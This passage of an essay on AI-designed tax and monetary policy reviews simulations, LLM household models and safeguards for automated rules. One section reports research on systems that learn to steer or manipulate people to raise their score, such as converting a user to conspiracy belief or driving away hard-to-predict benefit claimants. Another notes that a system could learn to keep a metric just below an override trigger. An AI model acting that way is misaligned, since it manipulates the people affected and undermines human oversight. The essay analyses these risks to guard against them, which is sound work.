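Zheng and colleagues then ran a version of the game with paid participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order. Participants earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, with part of their pay based on their results. The researchers used one fixed tax schedule taken from a trained planner, and divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

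With real people, the planner's schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better than no taxes. On a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players, it beat all the alternatives. The 16% lead from the simulation did not appear, but this test could hardly have shown it. In the simulation, taxes changed from period to period, and some of the lead came from encouraging trade between builders and gatherers. The test with real people used a fixed schedule, and the researchers switched off trading because they could not design a trading screen that participants found usable.

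People also did things the simulated workers had not learned to do, such as blocking others from wood and stone or trapping them in corners. With only five minutes under each tax system, people had little time to discover that shifting income between periods saves tax.

### What learning does and doesn't solve

In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues wrote that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers adapt along with the policy. That is true of tax rates, which the workers can see and have learned to respond to. But the researchers decided what the workers want and which actions they can take. The AI Economist is therefore a structural model that a computer solves by trial and error, and like any structural model it depends on its assumptions. The workers cannot hide income, emigrate or set up a company, so the planner never learns to cope with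 those responses. The researchers said that their results were not ready for use in real policy.

How fast simulated people learn is a further assumption. Assuming rational expectations avoids having to choose a speed, but is hard to believe in an economy of very different households. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, points out that to forecast interest rates, a person considering a mortgage would have to forecast how every kind of asset will be spread across the population. He wants a replacement that economists can compute, that fits the evidence on how people form expectations, and in which beliefs change when policy changes. He considers reinforcement learning a candidate.

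Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, tested how such a learner copes with a new monetary policy. A simulated household decides how much to save and how much money to hold. Holding money makes its purchases cheaper. The money supply stays constant for about 27 simulated years, then starts growing by 1% a day without announcement. The household adjusts only after many periods of experience, and it adjusts faster if it has already lived through such a change.

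After about 60 more simulated years, the learning household had cut its money holdings by 22% to 25%, while a household with rational expectations would cut them by about 90%. Inflation settled at around 1% a day if the learning household experimented a lot and 1.5% if it experimented little. Shi chose the amount of experimenting and most of the other settings without fitting them to data, so neither inflation figure is a forecast for a real country.

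Money growth of 1% a day would raise prices almost 38-fold in a year. Shi needed such a drastic change because the simulated household has trouble noticing a new policy when its rewards are similar under the old one. Most real policy changes are far smaller. In Leeper and Zha's model, by contrast, four years of slightly faster money growth could convince people that policy had changed. Shi's household can learn about a new policy only by living through it, while a real household can read about it in the news and react the same day.

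### One game for fitting and for policy

In *ADAGE*, Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) turned the two-level idea into a general game in which a leader moves first and followers, the simulated people, respond as best they can. The followers' behaviour depends on a set of numbers, θ, that the leader chooses.

If θ is a tax schedule and the leader's reward is the followers' total welfare, the leader is searching for a good policy. If θ instead describes something unknown about the simulated economy, and the reward is higher when simulated prices are closer to real ones, the same game fits the simulator to data, which is called calibration. Older simulations of this kind often gave people fixed habits, which a modeller had to rewrite or retrain whenever the policy changed. In ADAGE, the followers learn how to behave under every θ they might face.

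Evans and colleagues tested the policy version on a simulated economy with households, firms, banks and a government. Under the learned taxes, the simulated people worked less and consumed more, and welfare was well above the level without taxes, though that is a weak baseline. Calibration also doesn't show how people would react to something new, because very different economies can match the same past data, as in the earlier Phillips curve example.

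### Language models as simulated households

A language model can take an announcement into account, which Shi's household could not. Researchers can also describe a person in words and ask the model what that person would do, without writing down a formula for what everyone wants.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate 100 workers with occupations, opinions and incomes based on US census data, and another language model, the planner, to set their tax rates. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to each tax change. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when it could change taxes every 8 steps, and 90% when it had to wait 128 steps. Like the government in the earlier inflation example, a planner that doesn't wait learns from people who are still adjusting.

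The language models still relied on a formula, though. The program calculated each simulated worker's utility and could generate hints, for instance that cutting hours had made things worse and that more hours were needed. The experiment shows that a language model can follow such hints to a good answer, but it doesn't show that real workers would choose the same hours. The 120 steps also don't correspond to any particular number of months.

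*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. From about month 40, its language-model planner scored higher than both the Saez formula and US federal taxes on equality multiplied by productivity. The economy without taxes was the least productive, with unemployment above 10%, whereas in the AI Economist it was always the most productive. The two simulators cannot both be right about the same country, and simulation alone cannot show which one is wrong.

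Comparisons with survey data provide better evidence. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from six US household surveys. Some tasks concern reactions to policy, such as spending after the 2001 tax rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments. On the numerical tasks of this kind, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, made errors 13.6% smaller than those of a forecast that assumed no reaction.

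That improvement is modest partly because individual households are so unpredictable. A government mainly needs the average reaction, and random errors largely cancel out across a million households, but systematic errors do not. Huang and colleagues found that the models consistently predicted too much on some tasks and too little on others. If households spend $300 of a $600 payment on average and the model predicts $450, the government would overestimate the boost to spending by half, however many households it simulated.

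The models did just as well on survey data released after their training ended, so they were not just recalling answers. This check can't cover the payments of 2001 and 2008, which economists have written about for years. Boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, did best overall after training on the survey data. The most encouraging result is that a small language model Huang and colleagues trained on ordinary survey answers also improved on the policy tasks, which they had left out of its training.

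Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3.5 information like that available to people in the Bank of England's survey during the UK inflation surge. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before most of the surge, so it could not have memorised most of the outcomes. Its answers tracked the survey and official statistics at short horizons, reproduced differences between income groups and, like people's, responded strongly to food prices. But GPT-3.5 had no consistent model of consumer price inflation, so its success in one episode is little guide to how it would answer under another kind of monetary policy.

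### Economic world models

In AI, a world model is a program's internal representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Several groups proposed such models for whole economies in 2026. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels, from simulated people who follow fixed rules, through people who learn and institutions that change, to simulations that researchers keep matched to real data. Its survey of the field found that most work is on the lower levels and that validated economic mechanisms are rare.

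Mi, Ming and colleagues built an early version in November, described in *Economic World Model* (2026). They trained a neural network to copy how households in survey data change their spending and working hours, then placed the simulated households in a standard economic model. The simulated and real distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%, and a forecast of total output for 2024 was within 0.8% of the actual figure.

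Both figures are less impressive than they sound. The network predicts each household's spending by adding a change to the last recorded amount. Most households spend roughly what they spent before, so the distribution can look right even if the predicted changes are poor. Changes in individual households' behaviour, especially their working hours, were harder to predict. In an ordinary year, assuming that output grows at its usual rate often gives a close forecast too, and the simulator had difficulty with the sudden turn of 2020.

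Mi and colleagues also let a language model use the simulator to compare tax policies. In a simulated epidemic, this produced 10.29% more output than having a language model choose taxes directly. But they scored the policy in the same simulator that had helped to choose it, as in the first table.

Simulated households fitted to survey data can keep behaving as people did under the old policy. Mi and colleagues fit their households' behaviour and then hold it fixed. The households still react to their circumstances, but in the way people reacted under the policies of the survey years. If those people received surprise payments, the simulated households will respond to every payment as if it were a surprise, even after a law promises one in each recession. Language models may have the same problem, because most of what they learned about stimulus payments comes from reports on one-off payments.

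### Do economic models transfer better?

If fitted behaviour is tied to the past, economic theory might be a better guide to new situations. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with experiments in which people say how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a gamble. They fitted economic models of risk and flexible machine-learning methods to the answers of some groups, then predicted the answers of others.

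When the methods were fitted to and tested on the same group, machine learning predicted slightly better for most groups. To compare how well the methods predicted a new group, Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error any of them could achieve when fitted to that group, so 1 is about the best possible score. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for a leading economic model and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a machine-learning method called a random forest. The random forest did as well as the economic model at its best, but its largest errors were much larger.

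The gap almost vanished when every group had faced the same gambles. The economic models therefore had an advantage with unfamiliar questions, but not with unfamiliar people. A tax rate that no government has tried is like a new gamble, so theory should help predict how people will react to it. The result gives less reason to rely on theory when people answer the same question differently because they no longer trust the central bank. However, these models of risk don't include people's expectations about policy, so they could not have predicted such a shift.

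The evidence comes from choices between small gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, concludes that researchers need more evidence to know how broadly the result applies. It also cites a 2019 finding that structural models gave better advice than black-box methods when governments took cash-transfer programmes to new places.

### Evidence that would validate a simulator

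A good average fit to past data is not enough, because the planner picks the policy with the highest simulated score, which is often one the simulator is too optimistic about. If ten tax schedules would all work equally well and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, the planner will pick the one with the most inflated score. A fair test therefore has to check the forecast for the recommended policy itself and compare it with forecasts from simple alternatives, such as assuming people don't react or using a small structural model.

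Researchers should also fix their forecasts before they see the outcome. *S²-MAS* (2026) partly does this for China's 2018 tax reform, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. The researchers fixed their decision rules for 1,060 urban households before scoring the predictions, but they could not rule out that some of these households had appeared in the data used to develop the rules.

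For monetary policy, a natural test would be to fit a simulator to Britain from 1972 to 1992, tell the simulated people about the inflation target, and see whether inflation persistence falls as much as Benati found. Any language model used in the simulator would need to be trained only on text from before the target, because later text describes what happened. Success in one country could be luck, so the same simulator should then be tested on Canada, Sweden and New Zealand without further adjustment.

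Taxes and benefits allow stronger tests. A government could pay a benefit to some villages for one year and promise it to others for ten. Researchers would fit the simulator to the first group and forecast the second, to test whether it captures reactions to the promise as well as to the money. Games with paid participants could also run for weeks, with trading allowed, so that people have time to find loopholes. If they find loopholes that the simulated workers never found, the simulator's list of possible actions is too short.

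Mi and colleagues define three levels of success for models of simulated people who learn: matching standard economic models, reproducing real data, and identifying mechanisms that independent evidence supports and that hold in other settings. A planner that tries new policies needs the third level, because mechanisms that fit the same data can still predict different reactions.

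## Which designs keep an automated rule to its purpose as people adapt?

A planner trained on simulated people who react to its rules can learn to allow for their reactions. This ability becomes a risk when the planner's score only approximates what the designers want, because it can raise the score by changing people in ways nobody asked for. This differs from gaming, in which people change what the system measures.

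Hinterlang and Tänzer's programs, for example, scored better when the output gap was smaller. Suppose an economy produces 96 and could produce 100, so the gap is −4%. If the slump lasts for years, some unemployed people lose skills or stop looking for work, and the economy can produce only 97. The gap shrinks to about −1%, and the loss from it falls from 8 to about 0.5, though output is still 96. A system trained in a simulator where long slumps have this effect could learn to wait instead of lowering interest rates.

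### How a system can learn to steer people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this incentive using a news service that predicts which articles its users will click on. The service's program can become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing who the users are, or what they like, until they are easier to predict.

A benefit agency that pays in advance has to forecast each household's income. Suppose 800 households have steady pay and an average squared forecast error of 1, while 200 have irregular pay and an average squared error of 16. The overall average is 4. If the agency's software requires so much paperwork from irregular earners that half of them drop out, the average falls to about 2.7, even though no forecast has improved.

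Whether a program finds this shortcut depends on its training as well as its score. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one, the other became easier to predict on the next turn. Programs with ordinary training almost never exploited this. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. After that, programs often gave up accuracy on one turn to make the next turn easier.

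A finance ministry could build such an outer loop by accident. It might run a different version of the benefit formula in each of 20 regions and, each year, replace the four least accurate versions with copies of the four most accurate. A version that drove away irregular earners one year would look accurate the next, so the ministry would copy it to other regions.

Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that each program's effect on people helped its successor instead of itself. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where users' interests and loyalty shifted with what they saw. Scoring a program only on its next reward isn't a reliable safeguard either. In another test, a simple program trained this way, without an outer loop, gave up immediate reward for later gains most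 of the time in three of five runs.

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measured an organisation's ability to steer people by the largest average change it could cause in their data with any action open to it. They proved that this quantity, performative power, limits how much an organisation can gain by steering people instead of just learning from existing data. Competition and outside options reduce it, and in their model two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. Few people can switch to another tax authority or ask for their wages in another currency, so a government's system may have more of this power than most companies' systems.

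Steering is hardest to judge when the score depends on people's opinions, because the system can change those too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third on, so the system eventually scores higher by converting him. A public job service that scored its software by clients' monthly ratings might give the software a similar incentive, if a few discouraging months made a laid-off engineer content with casual work.

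Counting only the next rating would remove this incentive, but it would reward clickbait, which pleases people immediately but loses their trust later. Using the man's original opinions as the standard would ignore any good reasons he later had for changing his mind. Refitting to his current opinions doesn't help either, because by then he approves of what the system did. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and found that each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

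Under one cautious definition, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, and often only doing nothing qualifies. Monetary policy has no neutral way of doing nothing, because never changing the interest rate is itself a policy, and a dangerous one. Designers also can't forbid influence, because a commitment works by changing what people expect. They can instead require the influence to work through published rules that people can check, and judge the system on outcomes left out of its score, such as the number of people in work.

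### Simple formulas that work in many models

A formula with few inputs gives people little room to steer it and is less likely to depend on the mistakes of one model. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared interest-rate formulas in four models of the economy that differed in how they treated prices and spending. Simple formulas performed well across the models, while formulas with more coefficients could fit one model closely but often did badly in the others.

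Suppose a learned rule has a loss of 1 in the model it was trained in and 3 in every other plausible model, while a simple formula has a loss of 1.3 in all of them. The learned rule has a lower expected loss only if the designer is more than 85% sure that the training model is right, and few economists are that sure of any model.

Simple rules can also perform well. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found that a formula aimed only at steady wage growth came close to the best possible policy and still worked well under different assumptions about the model's parameters and the shocks. The best policy changed a great deal with the assumed form of wage contracts.

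The weak point in testing a rule across several models is the choice of models. All four models in the 1998 comparison assumed rational expectations, so a rule could have passed every test because the models shared a mistake. The rule that produced infinite swings in Cochrane and colleagues' tests did so only in models where people base their expectations on the past. A fair set of models should therefore include people who learn slowly and people who game the rule's inputs.

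### Data as officials first see them

Even a good formula can go wrong if its designers fitted or tested it on data that officials did not have at the time. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) recalculated the Taylor rule for 1987 to 1992 using the estimates Fed staff made in each quarter, then compared the results with those from data revised up to 1994. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points. Quarterly changes in the Fed's actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so the error from the data was about as large as an ordinary policy move.

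Waiting a quarter for the first official figures does not solve the problem. Orphanides found that a quarter's prescription changed by as much as 1.7 points over the following year, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points. Much of this change came from revisions to published output and inflation data.

Data revisions can also change how people explain past policy. In 1992 the Fed's rate was below what the Taylor rule gave on revised data, and some observers explained that the Fed was supporting an economy held back by financial problems. But on the data available at the time, the rule gave a lower rate than the Fed set. A system trained on the revised data would learn to copy extra support that the Fed had not intended.

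Designers can avoid some of the problems that data revisions cause by training and testing a rule only on figures as officials first saw them. They can also choose inputs whose errors cancel out. For example, one policy rule on the Fed's list starts from last quarter's interest rate, adds half the amount by which inflation exceeds its target, and subtracts the past year's rise in unemployment relative to its natural rate. If officials think the natural rate is 4% all year when it is 5%, the error is the same at the start and end of the year, so it doesn't affect the result.

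This formula, which performed so badly in backward-looking models, has another flaw. Cochrane and colleagues point out that it starts from last quarter's actual rate. If the Fed once sets the rate a percentage point below what the formula prescribes, the formula's later prescriptions build on that lower rate. They suggest starting instead from the rate the formula prescribed last quarter.

### Rules for changing the rule

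Every formula eventually goes out of date, but officials who can retrain a system whenever they like are exercising discretion. One answer is to set rules for updates as well. Officials would publish in advance the update dates, the data and tests they will use, and the largest change they will allow.

*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) helps to show how useful such a procedure is. In its model, a central bank announces the best long-term plan but abandons it with a constant probability, which the public knows. In the earlier oil-shock example, the loss was 0.50 when the bank chose afresh each year and 0.40 when it could commit. If there is an even chance that the bank will drop its promise about the second year, the lowest possible loss is 0.44. A promise that people only half believe therefore keeps more than half of the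 benefit of commitment, so anything that makes arbitrary changes less likely is useful.

A fixed revision date creates another problem, because people know when the current promises end. If the system starts afresh every January, a promise made in November lasts only two months. Officials could publish each new version a year before it takes effect, or require it to include the promises made under the previous one. Either would make the rule slower to correct.

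A limit on the size of each update restrains a system that would otherwise overreact. In the tax example with b = 250, unlimited refitting gave an average score of −12.5. If each update can move the rate by at most 2 points, the rate climbs to about 22% and then swings between roughly 21.3% and 23.3%, with an average score of about 4.9. The limit also reduces the system's performative power at each update, since a 2-point change can move the tax base by only 5 units.

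However, the limit does not help find the best rate, 14.3%. The climb from zero also takes more than ten updates, which would be over a decade for a tax that changes once a year. Small steps in the same direction also add up until people conclude that policy has changed, as in Leeper and Zha's simulations. A limit on the total change over several years would help with this, but it would restrict officials further.

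The Fed's new process for changing its stress-test models is one of the closest real examples. The freeze on buffers has the usual drawback of keeping an outdated number in force.

### An objective that offsets a known bias

In the earlier inflation example, a policymaker with the same goals as society ends up with 2% inflation and no reduction in unemployment. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does. Finding a person with the right opinions is hard, but designers of an automated system can choose the weights in its objective.

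The drawback appears when shocks hit. Suppose the loss is now

p² + (2 + e − (p − pe))²

where e is a shock that raises unemployment by e points unless surprise inflation offsets it. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. The policymaker sees each shock before choosing p, but people form their expectations beforehand.

| What the system minimises | Average inflation | Rise in unemployment after a 2-point shock | Society's average loss |
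|---|---|---|---|
| Society's own loss | 2% | 1 point | 10 |
| The same, with four times the weight on inflation | 0.5% | 1.6 points | 7.0 |
| Inflation only | 0% | 2 points | 8 |
| Society's own loss, plus 4 for each point of inflation | 0% | 1 point | 6 |

Extra weight on inflation lowers average inflation, but it also makes the system do too little about unemployment after a shock, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight is large but finite. The last row follows *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995), which proposed tying a central banker's rewards to actual inflation. A constant charge on each point of inflation exactly cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation and leaves the response to shocks unchanged.

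Svensson proposed a simpler version in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, in which society gives the central bank an inflation target equal to the best rate minus the bias. In the example the best rate is 0% and the bias is 2 points, so a system with society's weights and a target of −2% produces zero inflation on average. It responds to shocks as it would under Walsh's charge.

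Walsh's and Svensson's versions can give different results when training doesn't give the system the intended objective. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, concludes that a charge like Walsh's does better than a target when the central banker's preferences are uncertain. Suppose the system in the example ends up with half the intended weight on squared misses of its inflation goal. Inflation then settles at 2% with the target of −2%, but still at zero with the charge. If training distorted the weight on unemployment instead, both versions would miss by the same amount.

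The offset also has to match the bias, which can change. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, a central bank that cannot commit lets long-run inflation rise when competition between firms permanently weakens. In the example, if the gap between the natural rate of unemployment and the target grows from 2 points to 3, a charge of 4 leaves average inflation at 1%. Someone must then raise the charge to 6. The same person could lower it to get a brief boost in jobs, and people who expect this will not believe in the offset. A biased objective therefore moves the commitment problem from the interest rate to the objective, which helps only if the objective is harder to change than the interest rate.

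### Escape clauses and overrides

No rule covers every event, so most designs let people step in. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann studied a policymaker who appoints a conservative central banker and can dismiss the banker, but only by accepting a loss. That loss deters the policymaker from dismissing the banker over an ordinary shock. When a shock is extreme, the banker gives way to avoid dismissal, so dismissal is not needed then either.

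How much officials lose by overriding an automated system matters more than whether they have the right to override it. Suppose the system in the example always delivers zero inflation and people expect this. By overriding it and choosing inflation themselves, officials would reduce society's loss by 2 in a year with no shock and by 18 after a shock that adds 4 points to unemployment. If they lose the equivalent of 8 by overriding, they will do it only for shocks that add more than 2 points to unemployment or for very large shocks that lower it. If they lose nothing, they will override the system almost every year, people will expect this, and average inflation will return to 2%, as it would under discretion.

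Even a rare override raises unemployment in normal years, because people allow for it in the inflation they expect. If a 4-point shock has a 5% chance each year and officials would respond with about 3% inflation, people will expect about 0.15% inflation every year. In normal years, when the system keeps inflation at zero, unemployment will be about 0.15 points higher than it needs to be.

Designers can discourage exemptions from a rule by requiring a published reason, an expiry date or, as the Swiss debt brake does, a special majority. Exemptions from the EU's limits seem to have been easier to get, given how many countries soon asked for them.

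Lohmann's threat also works differently with software, because a central banker can give way to keep their job, while a program responds only to what its objective includes. Designers can add a penalty for each override, so that the system learns to deal with extreme shocks itself. If the override depends on a measured trigger, such as the unemployment rate, the system could also learn to keep that number just below the trigger, which brings back the incentive to steer. A person should therefore be able to override the system even when the trigger hasn't been reached.

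### Alarms for a rule that has stopped fitting

An alarm warns a rule's designers when outcomes differ from their expectations by more than chance would explain, but detecting such a difference can take years. Suppose a central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts normally have errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and people's adaptation to the rule adds half a point to every error. The average of n errors has a standard error of 1/√n, so the extra half point reaches two standard errors only after 16 quarters, or four years. If adaptation adds a quarter of a point, detecting it takes 16 years. Data revisions add more noise, and checking every quarter makes a false alarm likely eventually.

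Benefit agencies have far more data than central banks. An agency that checks 1,000 households a month against their employers' records could detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation within the first month. Alarms therefore protect benefit and tax formulas well but interest-rate rules poorly.

An alarm based on forecast errors can also miss a bad rule, because a bad rule can forecast perfectly, as the tax system did once it settled at 33.3%. The benefit agency's forecast errors would fall after it drove away irregular earners. To detect this steering, the agency would also have to monitor the people themselves, for instance by tracking how many irregular earners still claim. Krueger and colleagues similarly measured how far the simulated users and their interests had drifted from where they began.

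Designers can also measure a system's power over people directly. Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating how strongly position affects what people choose by using places where a platform's display changes abruptly, such as the step from the second position on a page to the third. A benefit cut-off allows a similar comparison, since families just above and just below it are otherwise much alike.

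Refitting a rule as soon as an alarm goes off may be a mistake, because the latest data come from the period when the rule was failing. It is safer to switch to a simple published formula while people investigate, but a false alarm then changes policy for no reason.

### Reasons and a person who answers for them

The public needs reasons that help it forecast what an automated system will do next. Publishing the system's decisions, or even its code, is not enough. Cochrane and colleagues argue that an observer cannot tell a complicated rule that changes over time from improvised discretion. Officials could test a published explanation by giving it to outsiders and asking them to predict the system's decisions in new situations. The explanation has failed if they predict no better than people who have seen only the past decisions.

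A person should also have to defend the reasons. The chapter *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* compares real institutions with ideal contracts and finds that New Zealand's came closest to the ideal, with clear procedures for setting short-run targets and a system for holding the central bank accountable. The same approach would work for software, since a government can put the head of the agency under contract, though it cannot usefully do the same with the program. Legislators would answer for the objective, and the head of the agency would answer for each new version and each override.

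An official who is blamed for overriding the system, but not for following it into a mistake, will tend to approve everything. Kocherlakota's account of the Fed in 2009 suggests that a committee can defer to a formula it is free to ignore. Officials should therefore have to explain inaction too, for example by reporting after every large forecast miss why nobody intervened.

### Where the designs conflict

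Making a rule more predictable also makes it easier to game, and the right balance depends on who can move the input. A central bank can publish how its interest rate responds to inflation with little risk, because no firm can shift the national inflation rate by itself. Publishing stress-test models is riskier, since a bank can change its mix of loans in weeks.

Simplicity has a similar drawback, because people need to fake only two things to game a benefit formula with two inputs. A formula with several inputs that are hard to fake is safer, though harder to explain.

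Size limits conflict with escape clauses, because the events that justify an exception often need a large move. Update schedules conflict with alarms. If an alarm lets officials rewrite the rule at once, the schedule no longer binds them. If it doesn't, a failing rule stays in force until the next scheduled update. Publishing a fallback formula in advance avoids most of this, because people can work out what will replace the rule.

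Learning about a policy's effects also conflicts with keeping it predictable. Policymakers could make small variations to see whether the effects had changed, but each variation would surprise someone who had relied on the rule. Such experiments are easier to justify for a benefit formula, where an agency can try a variation on a few hundred households and compensate them, than for an interest rate that affects every borrower at once.

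A rule is hard to justify in public when its objective differs from society's. If the best inflation rate is 2% and the inflation bias is 2 points, a system using Svensson's method would aim for 0%. The responsible official would then have to explain publicly that the government chose a target it doesn't want because it doesn't trust itself with the right one. Walsh's charge on inflation is easier to defend because it keeps the real goal and adds a stated penalty for exceeding it.
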